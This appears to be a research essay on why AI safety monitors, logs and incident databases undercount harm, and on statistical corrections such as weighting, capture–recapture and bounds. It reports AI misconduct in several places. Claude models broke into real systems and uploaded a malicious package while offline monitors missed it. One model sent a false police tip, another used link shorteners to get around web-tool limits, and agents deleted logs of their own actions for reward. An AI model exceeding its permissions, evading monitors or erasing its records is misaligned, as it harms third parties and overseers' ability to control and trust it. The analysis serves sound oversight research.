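Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of any harmful answer with fewer samples. They alter the model's activations to make harmful responses common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. A response that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a response. This let them estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

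They then used such estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen requests, with good results. But they had split their 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every "unseen" request was a rewording of one in the test set. Predicting risk for a new subject would be harder.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a risk forecast can be too low when the test set lacks a dangerous kind of prompt. If that kind makes up one prompt in 1,000, a test of 200 prompts will miss it 82% of the time, while a deployment of 10,000 will include about ten. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores used for the forecast come from other kinds of prompt. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models tested. The behaviour was mild, a response beginning with an offensive word, but the problem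 isn't specific to that behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that forecasts from small samples match the risks in larger ones, because better curve-fitting can't help if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning cut it by a factor of 3.2. The training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for an attack that no tester has thought of.

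*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and reports that the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution. A rate estimated from crowdworkers' attacks could therefore be far from the rate among ordinary users, even if no attempt had been cut short.

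## What do deployment and incident logs leave out?

Deployment logs record what real users asked for, so unlike red-teaming data, they aren't limited to what testers chose to try. But developers can train a detector on a logged event as an example of harm only after someone has recognised it as harmful. That usually happens because a detector flagged the event or someone complained, and many harmful events prompt neither a flag nor a complaint.

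### When reviewers read only what the detector flagged

Suppose a provider handles 100,000 conversations. Its detector flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 600 are harmful. If the reviewers read only those 1,000, every harmful conversation on record is one the detector caught, so its recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, will appear to be 100%.

To check this, the reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations and find five harmful ones, or 0.5%. At that rate, about 495 of the 99,000 are harmful. The detector therefore caught 600 of about 1,095 harmful conversations, a recall of about 55%.

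Medical statisticians call the error verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis, for example with a biopsy, mainly in patients who have already tested positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). For a harm detector it becomes

recall = F × h₁ / (F × h₁ + U × h₀)

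where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and h₁ and h₀ are the harmful shares among those that reviewers read in each group. The correction assumes that a conversation's chance of review within each group doesn't depend on whether it is harmful. A random draw guarantees this, but a reviewer who picks out suspicious-looking chats does not.

A team that runs the audit can still get the wrong answer if it simply adds the sampled conversations to the flagged ones.

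| Method | Apparent recall | Apparent share of harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations only | 100% | 100% |
| Flagged conversations and sample, pooled | 99% | 29% |
| Sample scaled up to all 99,000 | 55% | 0.4% |

Pooling counts each of the five missed conversations once, although each of them represents 99.

Five harmful conversations are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the harmful share runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the true recall could be between 34% and 79%. A sample of 10,000 with 50 harmful conversations would narrow this to between 48% and 62%. Even if a sample of 1,000 contained no harmful conversations, by the 3/n rule up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, and recall could be as low as 67%.

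Reviewers' mistakes matter more in the audit than among the flagged cases. If they wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, about one of the five is a mistake. The estimate of missed conversations then drops from 495 to about 400, and estimated recall rises to 60%.

A team might prefer to read conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, because more of them will be harmful. These make useful training examples, but the team can't apply their harm rate to the other unflagged conversations. The team would also miss harmful conversations that the detector scored as plainly safe. A random audit does find some of those, if someone with permission reads the sample before the retention period ends.

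### Retraining on the detector's own findings

The error grows if the developer trains the next detector on these reviews and treats everything unconfirmed as harmless. Suppose 500 of the 1,095 harmful conversations were bluntly worded, and the detector caught 450 of them. The other 595 used coded language, and it caught 150 of those. Another 405 conversations used the same coded language but were harmless.

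A coded conversation therefore has a true risk of 59.5% (595 in 1,000), but its risk in the training labels is only 15% (150 in 1,000). A new detector that flags everything above 50% will miss all 595 coded cases. Even if it catches every blunt one, its recall will be only 46%. Reviewers of the next batch will see no coded conversations, so the learned risk will fall to zero in the following round. Recall measured only on flagged cases will look perfect throughout.

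Hiding known cases is one way to test how a detector responds to such labels. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) applies this to road crashes whose official records don't mention an animal. The researchers relabel 25%, 50% or 75% of the confirmed wildlife crashes as ordinary ones, retrain their model on the corrupted labels, and measure how many of the hidden crashes it still flags. A safety team that copied the test should hide the kinds of harm that its old detector scored lowest. Hiding cases at random would make the test too easy, because the remaining labelled examples would closely resemble the hidden ones.

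### What Anthropic found when it searched again

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly searched its records for events it had missed. The first searches covered cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to break into practice machines. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and Claude broke into real systems.

According to Anthropic's September assessment of these incidents, an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. An AI agent had selected the transcripts to scan and had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that was to investigate the incidents. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January.

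Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A random audit would reveal little about the remaining 472 million transcripts. Even if reviewers read 100,000 of them and found no incidents, there could still be up to about 14,000 by the 3/n rule. For events this rare, it is better to test whether the search finds incidents the team already knows about. The wider search found all four, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

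Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a set of offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and this led the monitor to treat the upload as causing no real harm. Records based only on those monitors would have left this incident out.

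Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less severe events. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

In one of these events, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police. It had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it had seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions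 prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators (police account in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Both organisations had a record of the event for 72 days without recognising it. In the terms used earlier, the event had an outcome but no label. If this had happened in customer traffic that the provider deletes after 30 days unless flagged, the text would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked for it.

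A search also finds mainly the kinds of events it was designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes earlier monitors that searched recent evaluations of unreleased models for escapes from the test environment and for configuration errors. Those monitors were not designed to find a released model filling in a form on a website it was allowed to visit.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built tooling that blocked every case from the October review in tests. Those tests are necessary, but they cover only cases that Anthropic had already found.

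### Logs that lose records and datasets that remove them

Some events never reach a log, or disappear from it later. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents deleted records of their own actions when asked to, and also unprompted when doing so increased their reward. Logging software also loses records when a component restarts or a connection fails.

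Engineers often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it. Altering or removing an entry breaks the chain. But as Theodoro points out, an entry that the software never wrote leaves no gap, so an intact chain doesn't prove that the log is complete.

Deletion by the agent is much worse for a detector than accidental loss, because an agent rewarded for hiding its mistakes will remove the records the detector most needs, and the remaining log can look entirely normal.

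Researchers outside the companies mostly work with public collections of chats, which also have gaps. Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* (2024) by offering people free access to ChatGPT. The open version excludes conversations that moderation tools marked as toxic, but approved researchers can study them in a separate, restricted version.

The open version of such a dataset can mislead anyone who treats it as a sample of harmless chats. Suppose the provider in the earlier example published its 99,000 unflagged conversations. About 495 of these would be harmful, and a developer who used them all as harmless training data would teach a new detector to ignore the harmful ones. The dataset would also lack the 400 harmless conversations that the detector had wrongly flagged. Harmless conversations that look harmful are the most useful for measuring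 false alarms. Without them, the old detector would raise no false alarms on the published data, and a similar detector would probably raise very few.

### From an event to a public database

Public incident databases cover many companies, but an event has to pass several steps to enter one. Somebody must notice it, recognise that AI was involved and report it, and the database must then accept the report. The chance that an event is recorded is

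P(noticed) × P(recognised as AI-related) × P(reported) × P(accepted)

where each probability is for events that passed the previous step.

Moderate differences at each step can multiply into a large difference in the record. Suppose there are 1,000 fake videos of politicians, and the four probabilities are 90%, 90%, 80% and 90%. The database will list about 583 of them. If there are also 1,000 private chats in which a model gave dangerous medical advice, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 10% and 50%, the database will list about one. A company that chose its detector's training topics from this database would collect many examples of fake videos and almost none of dangerous medical advice.

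The false police tip did not pass any of these steps in the usual way. A spam filter removed it before investigators could read it, and nothing on the form showed that a model had written it. The public knows about it only because Anthropic searched its own transcripts and disclosed what it found.

Two of the best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. People submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review them before publication, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated material.

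*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The two define incidents differently, and both sometimes combine several related events in one entry, so the difference in size does not show how many incidents the smaller database missed.

The entries also depend on who writes about AI and who submits what they read. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that most incidents involved systems from American companies. The submissions are concentrated among even fewer people than the crowdworkers' red-teaming data from 2022.

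*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to US regulators. It warns that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. That could reflect more users, more harm per user or more attention from journalists, and the incident counts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

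### Estimating what every list missed

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many AI incidents the public databases miss. Statisticians have a standard method for similar problems, called capture–recapture, which is also used to count animals. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group indicates what share of the population they marked.

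With two incident lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both. The first list contains 30% of the incidents on the second. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The lists have 440 different incidents between them, so both missed 560.

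The capture–recapture estimate is right only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, but the press covered only 400. One database lists 300 of the 400 and another lists 200, chosen independently, so 150 appear on both. The estimate is then 300 × 200 / 150 = 400, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 600. The usual 95% interval is narrow, from about 377 to 422, but excludes the true total.

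An analyst can instead allow for a stated amount of dependence. If a is the number of incidents only on the first list and b the number only on the second, then

incidents on neither list = θ × a × b / m

Here θ is an odds ratio that measures how strongly the two lists are linked, with 1 meaning independence. In the newspaper example, a is 150 and b is 50, so there would be 50 unlisted incidents if the lists were independent. The true number is 650, which requires a θ of 13. An analyst who allowed for any value up to 5 would put the total at no more than 600, which is far too low. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals based on such a limit, but an analyst can't determine the right limit from two lists alone.

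This choice can affect estimates for other hidden populations too. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) allows for dependence between lists and for some people being harder to find than others, and it estimates a higher undercount than earlier studies did.

An estimate of total harm needs both the number of missing incidents and an assumption about their severity. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both the number of incidents that every reporting system missed and the deaths in them. Unreported AI incidents could be less serious than reported ones, or only less visible.

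Theodoro used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions agents took. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while he shut down and restarted parts of the logging system. Each action could leave a trace in the sender's log, the receiver's log and the final state of the environment, such as a changed customer record. A separate ledger, which the estimate did not use, recorded the true number of actions so that he could check the result.

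Theodoro excluded 23 runs because of problems with their records. In the remaining 277, the 95% interval contained the true number 269 times when the final state was included, but only 10 times without it. Both logs passed through equipment that failed at the same time, so an action missing from one was likely to be missing from the other. The final state was a different kind of record, and adding it made the estimate reliable. For AI incidents, hospital records or insurance claims might be similarly independent of the press.

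Capture–recapture failed in a simulation where actions that left no trace in the final state were 20% more likely to disappear from the logs. The interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so the problem was not apparent from the results. Reading a confidential file without changing anything, for example, leaves no trace in the final state. If an agent does this and also deletes the log entry, capture–recapture is likely to miss it.

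### What developers must report by law

Companies have records that journalists never see, so a legal duty to report could fill some of the gaps in public databases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database.

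The law's definition covers four kinds of event, and three of them require actual harm.

| Event under SB 53 | Does it count if someone prevented the harm? |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | No, death or injury must result |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | No, harm must result |
| The developer loses control of a model | No, death or injury must result |
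| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it |

A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. So a blocked attempt to steal a model's weights would not be reportable under the first category.

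New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The amended act is largely modelled on California's law, so it too focuses on severe harm that has already occurred. The false police tip injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic, so neither law appears to require a report. The same seems true of Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

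California's deadline also starts when an incident is discovered. In the police case, a 15-day limit would have begun on 28 September, 72 days after the event. An incident that nobody discovers has no deadline, so a developer with poor monitoring may have fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring.

The public will see only part of what developers submit. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a yearly report to the legislature on the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. These reports could show trends, but a detector needs the transcripts themselves.

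### Near misses in aviation and AI

Aviation safety reports cover events that nearly caused harm, as well as accidents. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential accounts of near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces aviation rules. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded.

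This arrangement rewards people for reporting events they could have kept quiet. A company that discloses an AI near miss mainly gets bad publicity, and a competitor that never looked for similar events gets none. Aviation databases partly inspired the AI Incident Database, which accepts "near harm" but offers no comparable protection from penalties.

Near misses usually far outnumber accidents, but the OECD's monitor lists fewer hazards than incidents. Its hazards aren't the same as near misses, but the imbalance suggests that most AI near misses never become public. We would expect this from databases built from news, since blocked actions are rarely reported.

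Voluntary reports can't measure how often near misses happen, even in aviation, because nobody knows what share of them people report. Many airlines therefore also analyse flight-recorder data from routine flights, looking for events such as unusually steep descents. This doesn't depend on a pilot noticing or reporting a problem, but it finds only the patterns that analysts have programmed the software to detect.

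AI developers could collect near misses in a similar way, since their blockers already stop risky actions automatically. If they stored the full context of every stop and a random sample of uninterrupted runs, they could compare near misses with ordinary behaviour. Investigators can often calculate from recorded flight paths how close two aircraft came to colliding, but a blocked agent leaves no comparable record because its next actions never happened.

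## Can statistical methods correct for the missing outcomes?

Statistical methods can sometimes recover the true rate of harm from an incomplete log, but only with some knowledge or assumptions about the missing cases. The most precise methods require a record of everything that influenced the decision to stop a run, while those with the fewest requirements give only a range of possible rates.

Of the 1,000 agent runs described earlier, 100 were risky, and a monitor stopped 80 of those. Ten of the remaining 20 caused harm, while the 900 safe runs caused none. The harm rate among finished runs is 1.1%, but the true rate without the monitor is 5%.

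### Weighting the runs that finished

Inverse-probability weighting gives each observed case a weight of one divided by its probability of being observed. When cases are missing because observation ended early, statisticians call the method inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. Suppose the log records which runs were risky. One in five risky runs finished, so each of those 20 runs gets a weight of 5 and represents itself and four stopped runs. Every safe run finished, so each gets a weight of 1. The ten harms then count as 50 in 1,000 runs, which matches the true rate of 5%.

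When a monitor can stop a run at any step, the weight of a run that has not been stopped is

weight = 1 / [(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …]

where h₁ is the chance of a stop at step 1, h₂ the chance at step 2 and so on, given the record up to that point. A run that faced a 10% chance of being stopped at each of 20 steps had a 12% chance of finishing, so its weight is about 8. A developer can use the same weights in training, so that a detector learns from the 20 finished risky runs as if there were 100.

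Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, study safety models for drug discovery, which have a similar gap because chemists drop compounds that look toxic before anyone tests them. They explain that weighting requires data that are missing at random given the record. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being observed (overlap), and the analyst must know that chance or estimate it well. They warn that these conditions may fail if chemists rejected compounds on expert judgement that nobody wrote down.

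An unrecorded hunch would bias the estimate in the agent example in the same way. Suppose a human overseer stopped the 80 most dangerous of the risky runs, and the 20 that finished caused only two harms. The weighted estimate would be 2 × 5 = 10 harms in 1,000 runs, or 1%, even if the stopped runs would have caused another 48.

Weights also become unreliable when few risky runs finish. If the monitor had stopped an arbitrary 98 of the 100, the remaining two would each have a weight of 50. The estimate would be 0%, 5% or 10%, depending on whether neither, one or both caused harm.

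Weighting can fail even when the weights are moderate. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested whether weighting could recover a known rate, which was how often a model's written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it really led to the model's answer. The rate was 50.7% across all problems but about 58% among those the model solved. Weighting the solved problems based on their number of steps lowered the estimate only to 56.4%, and a more flexible version gave 55.5%. No weight was above 4, so extreme weights can't explain the failure. The number of steps probably left out much of what connected correct answers with faithful reasoning.

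### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines weights with a second model, which predicts each run's outcome from its record. If m is the predicted risk, w the weight and Y the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm), the estimate is

harm rate = average of m over all runs + (sum of w × (Y − m) over finished runs) / number of runs

The first part predicts the outcome of every run. The second uses the finished runs, weighted, to correct the predictions. Apart from sampling noise, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

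In the agent example, the correct prediction for a risky run is 50% and the correct weight is 5. The table shows what happens when one or both are wrong.

| Predicted risk of a risky run | Weight of a finished risky run | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (right) | 2 (wrong) | 5.0% |
| 30% (wrong) | 5 (right) | 5.0% |
| 30% (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 3.8% |

In the middle row, the predictions alone give 30 harms. The 20 finished risky runs caused ten harms instead of the predicted six. Multiplying that difference of four by five gives the missing 20 harms, which are added to the 30.

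In safety data, both models are likely to be wrong at the same time. If an overseer acted on something that the log doesn't contain, neither the predictions nor the weights can adjust for it. And if no risky run finished, the predictions for risky runs are extrapolated from safe ones, with no outcomes from risky runs to correct them.

Researchers have used doubly robust methods to train language models on human preferences. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that protects training against errors in either the reward model or the reference policy, the model that training starts from. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a similar method on synthetic data. With one of its two models correct, the method achieved a reward between 0.8 and 0.95, where the best possible was 1. Both papers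 address wrong models of what people prefer, not harmful responses missing from the comparisons.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a selection model in the 1970s for data in which unrecorded factors influence both selection and outcome. A classic use is estimating wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to agent runs, the model has two equations:

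a run finishes if a + u > 0

severity of harm = b + e

Here a and b depend on the recorded features, while u and e stand for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average severity among finished runs is then

b + ρ × σ × φ(a) / Φ(a)

where σ is the standard deviation of e, φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area to its left, which equals the chance of finishing. The second term is the bias. If ρ is −0.5, runs with a 50% chance of finishing look 0.4 standard deviations milder than they should, and runs with a 10% chance look 0.9 milder. An analyst can estimate ρ from how severity changes with the chance of finishing, then subtract the bias.

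This works well only if some factor changes the chance of a stop without affecting the harm. If a company assigned runs at random to strict and lenient overseers, for example, the overseer's strictness would be such a factor. An automatic guard with fixed settings rarely provides one, because its decision depends only on the text, and whatever in the text changes that decision may also be related to the harm. Without such a factor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution, which describes harm poorly if most runs cause none and a few cause a great deal.

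*FLOSS* (2025) uses a different kind of extra variable for machine learning on users' own devices, where some users opt out of sharing data. This variable, such as a device's processing power, is related to the data but doesn't itself drive the missingness. The method also assumes that users' willingness to share depends on how satisfied they are with the system. According to the paper, unbiased inference is impossible without some such assumption when data are missing not at random.

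### Learning from confirmed harms and unlabelled records

A safety team often has some confirmed cases of harm and a much larger set of records that nobody has judged. Positive–unlabelled learning avoids treating the unjudged records as harmless. In its simplest form, it assumes that every harmful case has the same chance c of being found and labelled. Then

P(labelled | x) = c × P(harm | x)

so dividing the learned score by c gives the true risk.

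The provider in the earlier audit example had found 600 of about 1,095 harmful conversations, so c was about 55%. Its detector had learned a risk of 15% for conversations in coded language. Dividing by 0.55 raises this to 27%, far below the true 59.5%. The method fails because the old detector had caught 90% of the bluntly worded harmful conversations but only 25% of the coded ones. Dividing by 0.25 would give about the right answer, but the team would need to audit coded conversations to learn that number.

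*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses positive–unlabelled learning to find false alarms from agent safety monitors, rather than missed harms. In its four main tests, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. Each test had 40 runs that people had verified as safe, plus unlabelled alarms. The monitor accepted all the verified runs, whereas the false alarms are safe runs that it rejected, so the two groups may look quite different. The method therefore shifts the verified runs towards the monitor's decision boundary before comparing them with the alarms.

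It then ranks the alarms so that reviewers see those most likely to be false first. Among the top 27 of 510 alarms, it found about 23 false ones on average, compared with 17 for the best existing method and 12 for the monitor's own scores. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, it found 94 false ones in the top 5%, compared with 66. The ranking can save reviewers a lot of time, but it can't find harmful runs that raised no alarm.

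*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares several corrections for reward models that learn from feedback such as a user copying an answer. A copied answer is probably good, but an uncopied one may be bad, or the user may have read it and left. Users also copy some kinds of answer much more often than others.

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate the chance p that an answer is good and another to estimate the chance t that the user reacts. An uncopied answer is then good with probability

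p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

For example, if p is 60% and t is 50%, the answer still has a 43% chance of being good. Training uses these probabilities as labels and updates them as the networks improve.

The researchers hid some of the ratings in fully rated datasets to imitate missing feedback, then tested the reward models on the full ratings. The table gives results for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions.

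| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Treat every unlabelled answer as bad | 0.55 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.50 |
| A standard positive–unlabelled method | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.79 |

Basic weighting helped little, and basic doubly robust estimation did worse than no correction. In this comparison, both methods still treated unlabelled answers as bad, so they kept the wrong labels. More elaborate versions of both reached about 0.7. The researchers also used some of the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had a HarmBench safety score of 0.93 with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with no correction.

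ImplicitRM has a weakness that the test may not have exposed. The data show only how often users copy each kind of answer, which is p × t. If users copy 10% of some kind of answer, it could be that only 10% are good and users copy them all, or that all are good and users copy one in ten. Wang and colleagues prove that training is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but no one can confirm that from the feedback alone.

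Other recent safety work uses unlabelled data for different purposes. *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (2025) trains image generators to avoid sensitive images without needing images labelled as normal. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) trains guards on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one to reduce annotation. These methods, like those of Yan and Wang and their colleagues, work on material that exists and lacks only a label, so none of them corrects a guard for endings that an earlier guard cut off.

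### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate a range instead. As *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Manski derived bounds in 1990 by filling in missing outcomes with the most extreme values possible. For harm, the extremes are that no stopped run would have caused it and that every one would have:

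lowest rate = observed harms / all runs

highest rate = (observed harms + stopped runs) / all runs

In the agent example, the range is 10 to 90 harms in 1,000 runs, or 1% to 9%. Its width always equals the share of runs that the monitor stopped, so collecting more runs would not narrow it.

| What the monitor did | Weighted estimate | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped 80 of 100 risky runs, with the risk marker in the log | 5% | 1% to 9% |
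| Stopped 80 of 100 risky runs, with no marker in the log | 1.1% | 1% to 9% |
| Stopped all 100 risky runs | None possible | 0% to 10% |

The marker gives the true 5% only if we also assume that the monitor chose arbitrarily among the risky runs. By itself, the marker doesn't narrow the range.

If the monitor stops every risky run, there are no finished risky runs to weight. The range for the whole log is only slightly wider than before, but a detector needs the risk for each kind of run. For risky runs, the range was 10% to 90% when 20 of them finished, and it becomes 0% to 100% when none do. A consistent monitor therefore leaves the least data to learn from. Dunn and Beltran reach the same conclusion about drug safety rules that chemists apply without exception, and suggest that bounds may be better than poorly supported estimates. They add that a rejected compound isn't necessarily toxic.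 Similarly, half of the risky runs would have done no harm.

Bounds can also allow for mistakes in the labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on a language model's error rates to bound how common something is. Suppose a judge model marks 2% of finished responses as harmful, catches between 80% and 95% of the harmful ones, and wrongly marks between 0.5% and 1% of the harmless ones. Then between about 1.1% and 1.9% of finished responses are actually harmful. The stopped runs add further uncertainty.

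Extra information can raise the lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that explores part of the tree of possible responses to a prompt and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Unexplored responses can only add to this total, so it is a guaranteed minimum if the judgements of harm are right.

### Sensitivity analysis

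Worst-case bounds include possibilities that few people would take seriously, such as a monitor that stops only harmless runs. Sensitivity analysis replaces these extremes with a stated assumption about how much the stopped runs differed from the completed ones, then varies that assumption.

One way is to assume that the odds of harm were some number of times higher in the stopped runs than in the finished ones. The table applies this assumption to the agent example without the risk marker.

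| Odds of harm in stopped runs, compared with finished runs | Harms prevented | Harm rate without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 10 times higher | 7.9 | 1.8% |
| 91 times higher | 40 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 times higher | 73 | 8.3% |

Reaching the true answer requires a factor of 91. Large factors are to be expected when harm is rare and a monitor is good at spotting it, because a better monitor makes the stopped runs differ more from the finished ones. An analyst might consider a factor of 10 generous and report a range of 1.1% to 1.8%, which would miss the true answer.

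An analyst can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose an operator would switch the monitor off if the agent caused harm in fewer than 2% of runs without it. The log already contains ten harms, so the rate stays below 2% only if the stopped runs would have added fewer than ten more, or fewer than one in eight of the 80 stopped runs. Reviewers might be able to judge whether that is plausible by reading a few of the stopped runs, even if they can't estimate the rate precisely.

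### Filling in the missing labels

Another approach is to give the missing cases provisional labels and train on everything. Chang and Wiens developed a method of this kind for medical data in which untested patients count as healthy. They train one model to predict illness from the tested patients, and another to predict who gets tested. They then repeatedly label each untested patient with the first model's current prediction and retrain that model on all the patients. During retraining, a penalty lowers the predictions for untested patients, and is stronger for those doctors were more likely to test. This is meant to offset the advantage that frequently tested groups have in the labels.

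Chang and Wiens evaluated their method on simulated patients, a quarter of whom had been tested for the illness. The median AUC for telling sick patients from healthy ones was 0.787 for their method and 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. Ignoring the untested patients gave a better median, 0.815. But when the researchers varied the pattern of illness, that approach fell to 0.623 in the worst case, while their method fell only to 0.768. Their method also treated the two groups of patients more equally.

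They then took hospital records of 5,301 patients, some of whom developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hid outcomes according to simulated testing rules. Their method reached a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the outcomes. The correction recovered most of the performance lost to missing labels, but even the model trained on complete data predicted only weakly.

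Chang and Wiens note that the method can't learn about patients whom doctors never test. If a monitor stops every risky run, the first model predicts no harm, and retraining on its own predictions reinforces them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling this gap with expert decisions. When experts almost always make the same decision about some kind of case, the analyst uses that decision as the label. In the child maltreatment data described earlier, they labelled calls low-risk if the predicted chance of investigation was below 5%. They could then correct the remaining bias by weighting. In the partly synthetic data, the new labels fixed the model's scores for the calls that workers had dismissed. In the real data, the new labels made no difference to overall performance, because workers had confidently dismissed so few calls.

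The method works only if consistent decisions are correct. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. The problem is worse with an automatic guard, which makes the same decision about the same text every time, right or wrong. Labelling all 100 risky runs harmful because the monitor always stops them would give a harm rate of 10%, twice the true rate. Agreement among several people who judged the runs independently would be better evidence.

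### Letting some flagged cases through

The most direct correction is to let a random sample of flagged cases continue. The developer then knows each case's chance of being observed, so the weights are exact and unrecorded hunches can't bias them. Randomly auditing unflagged traffic works for the same reason.

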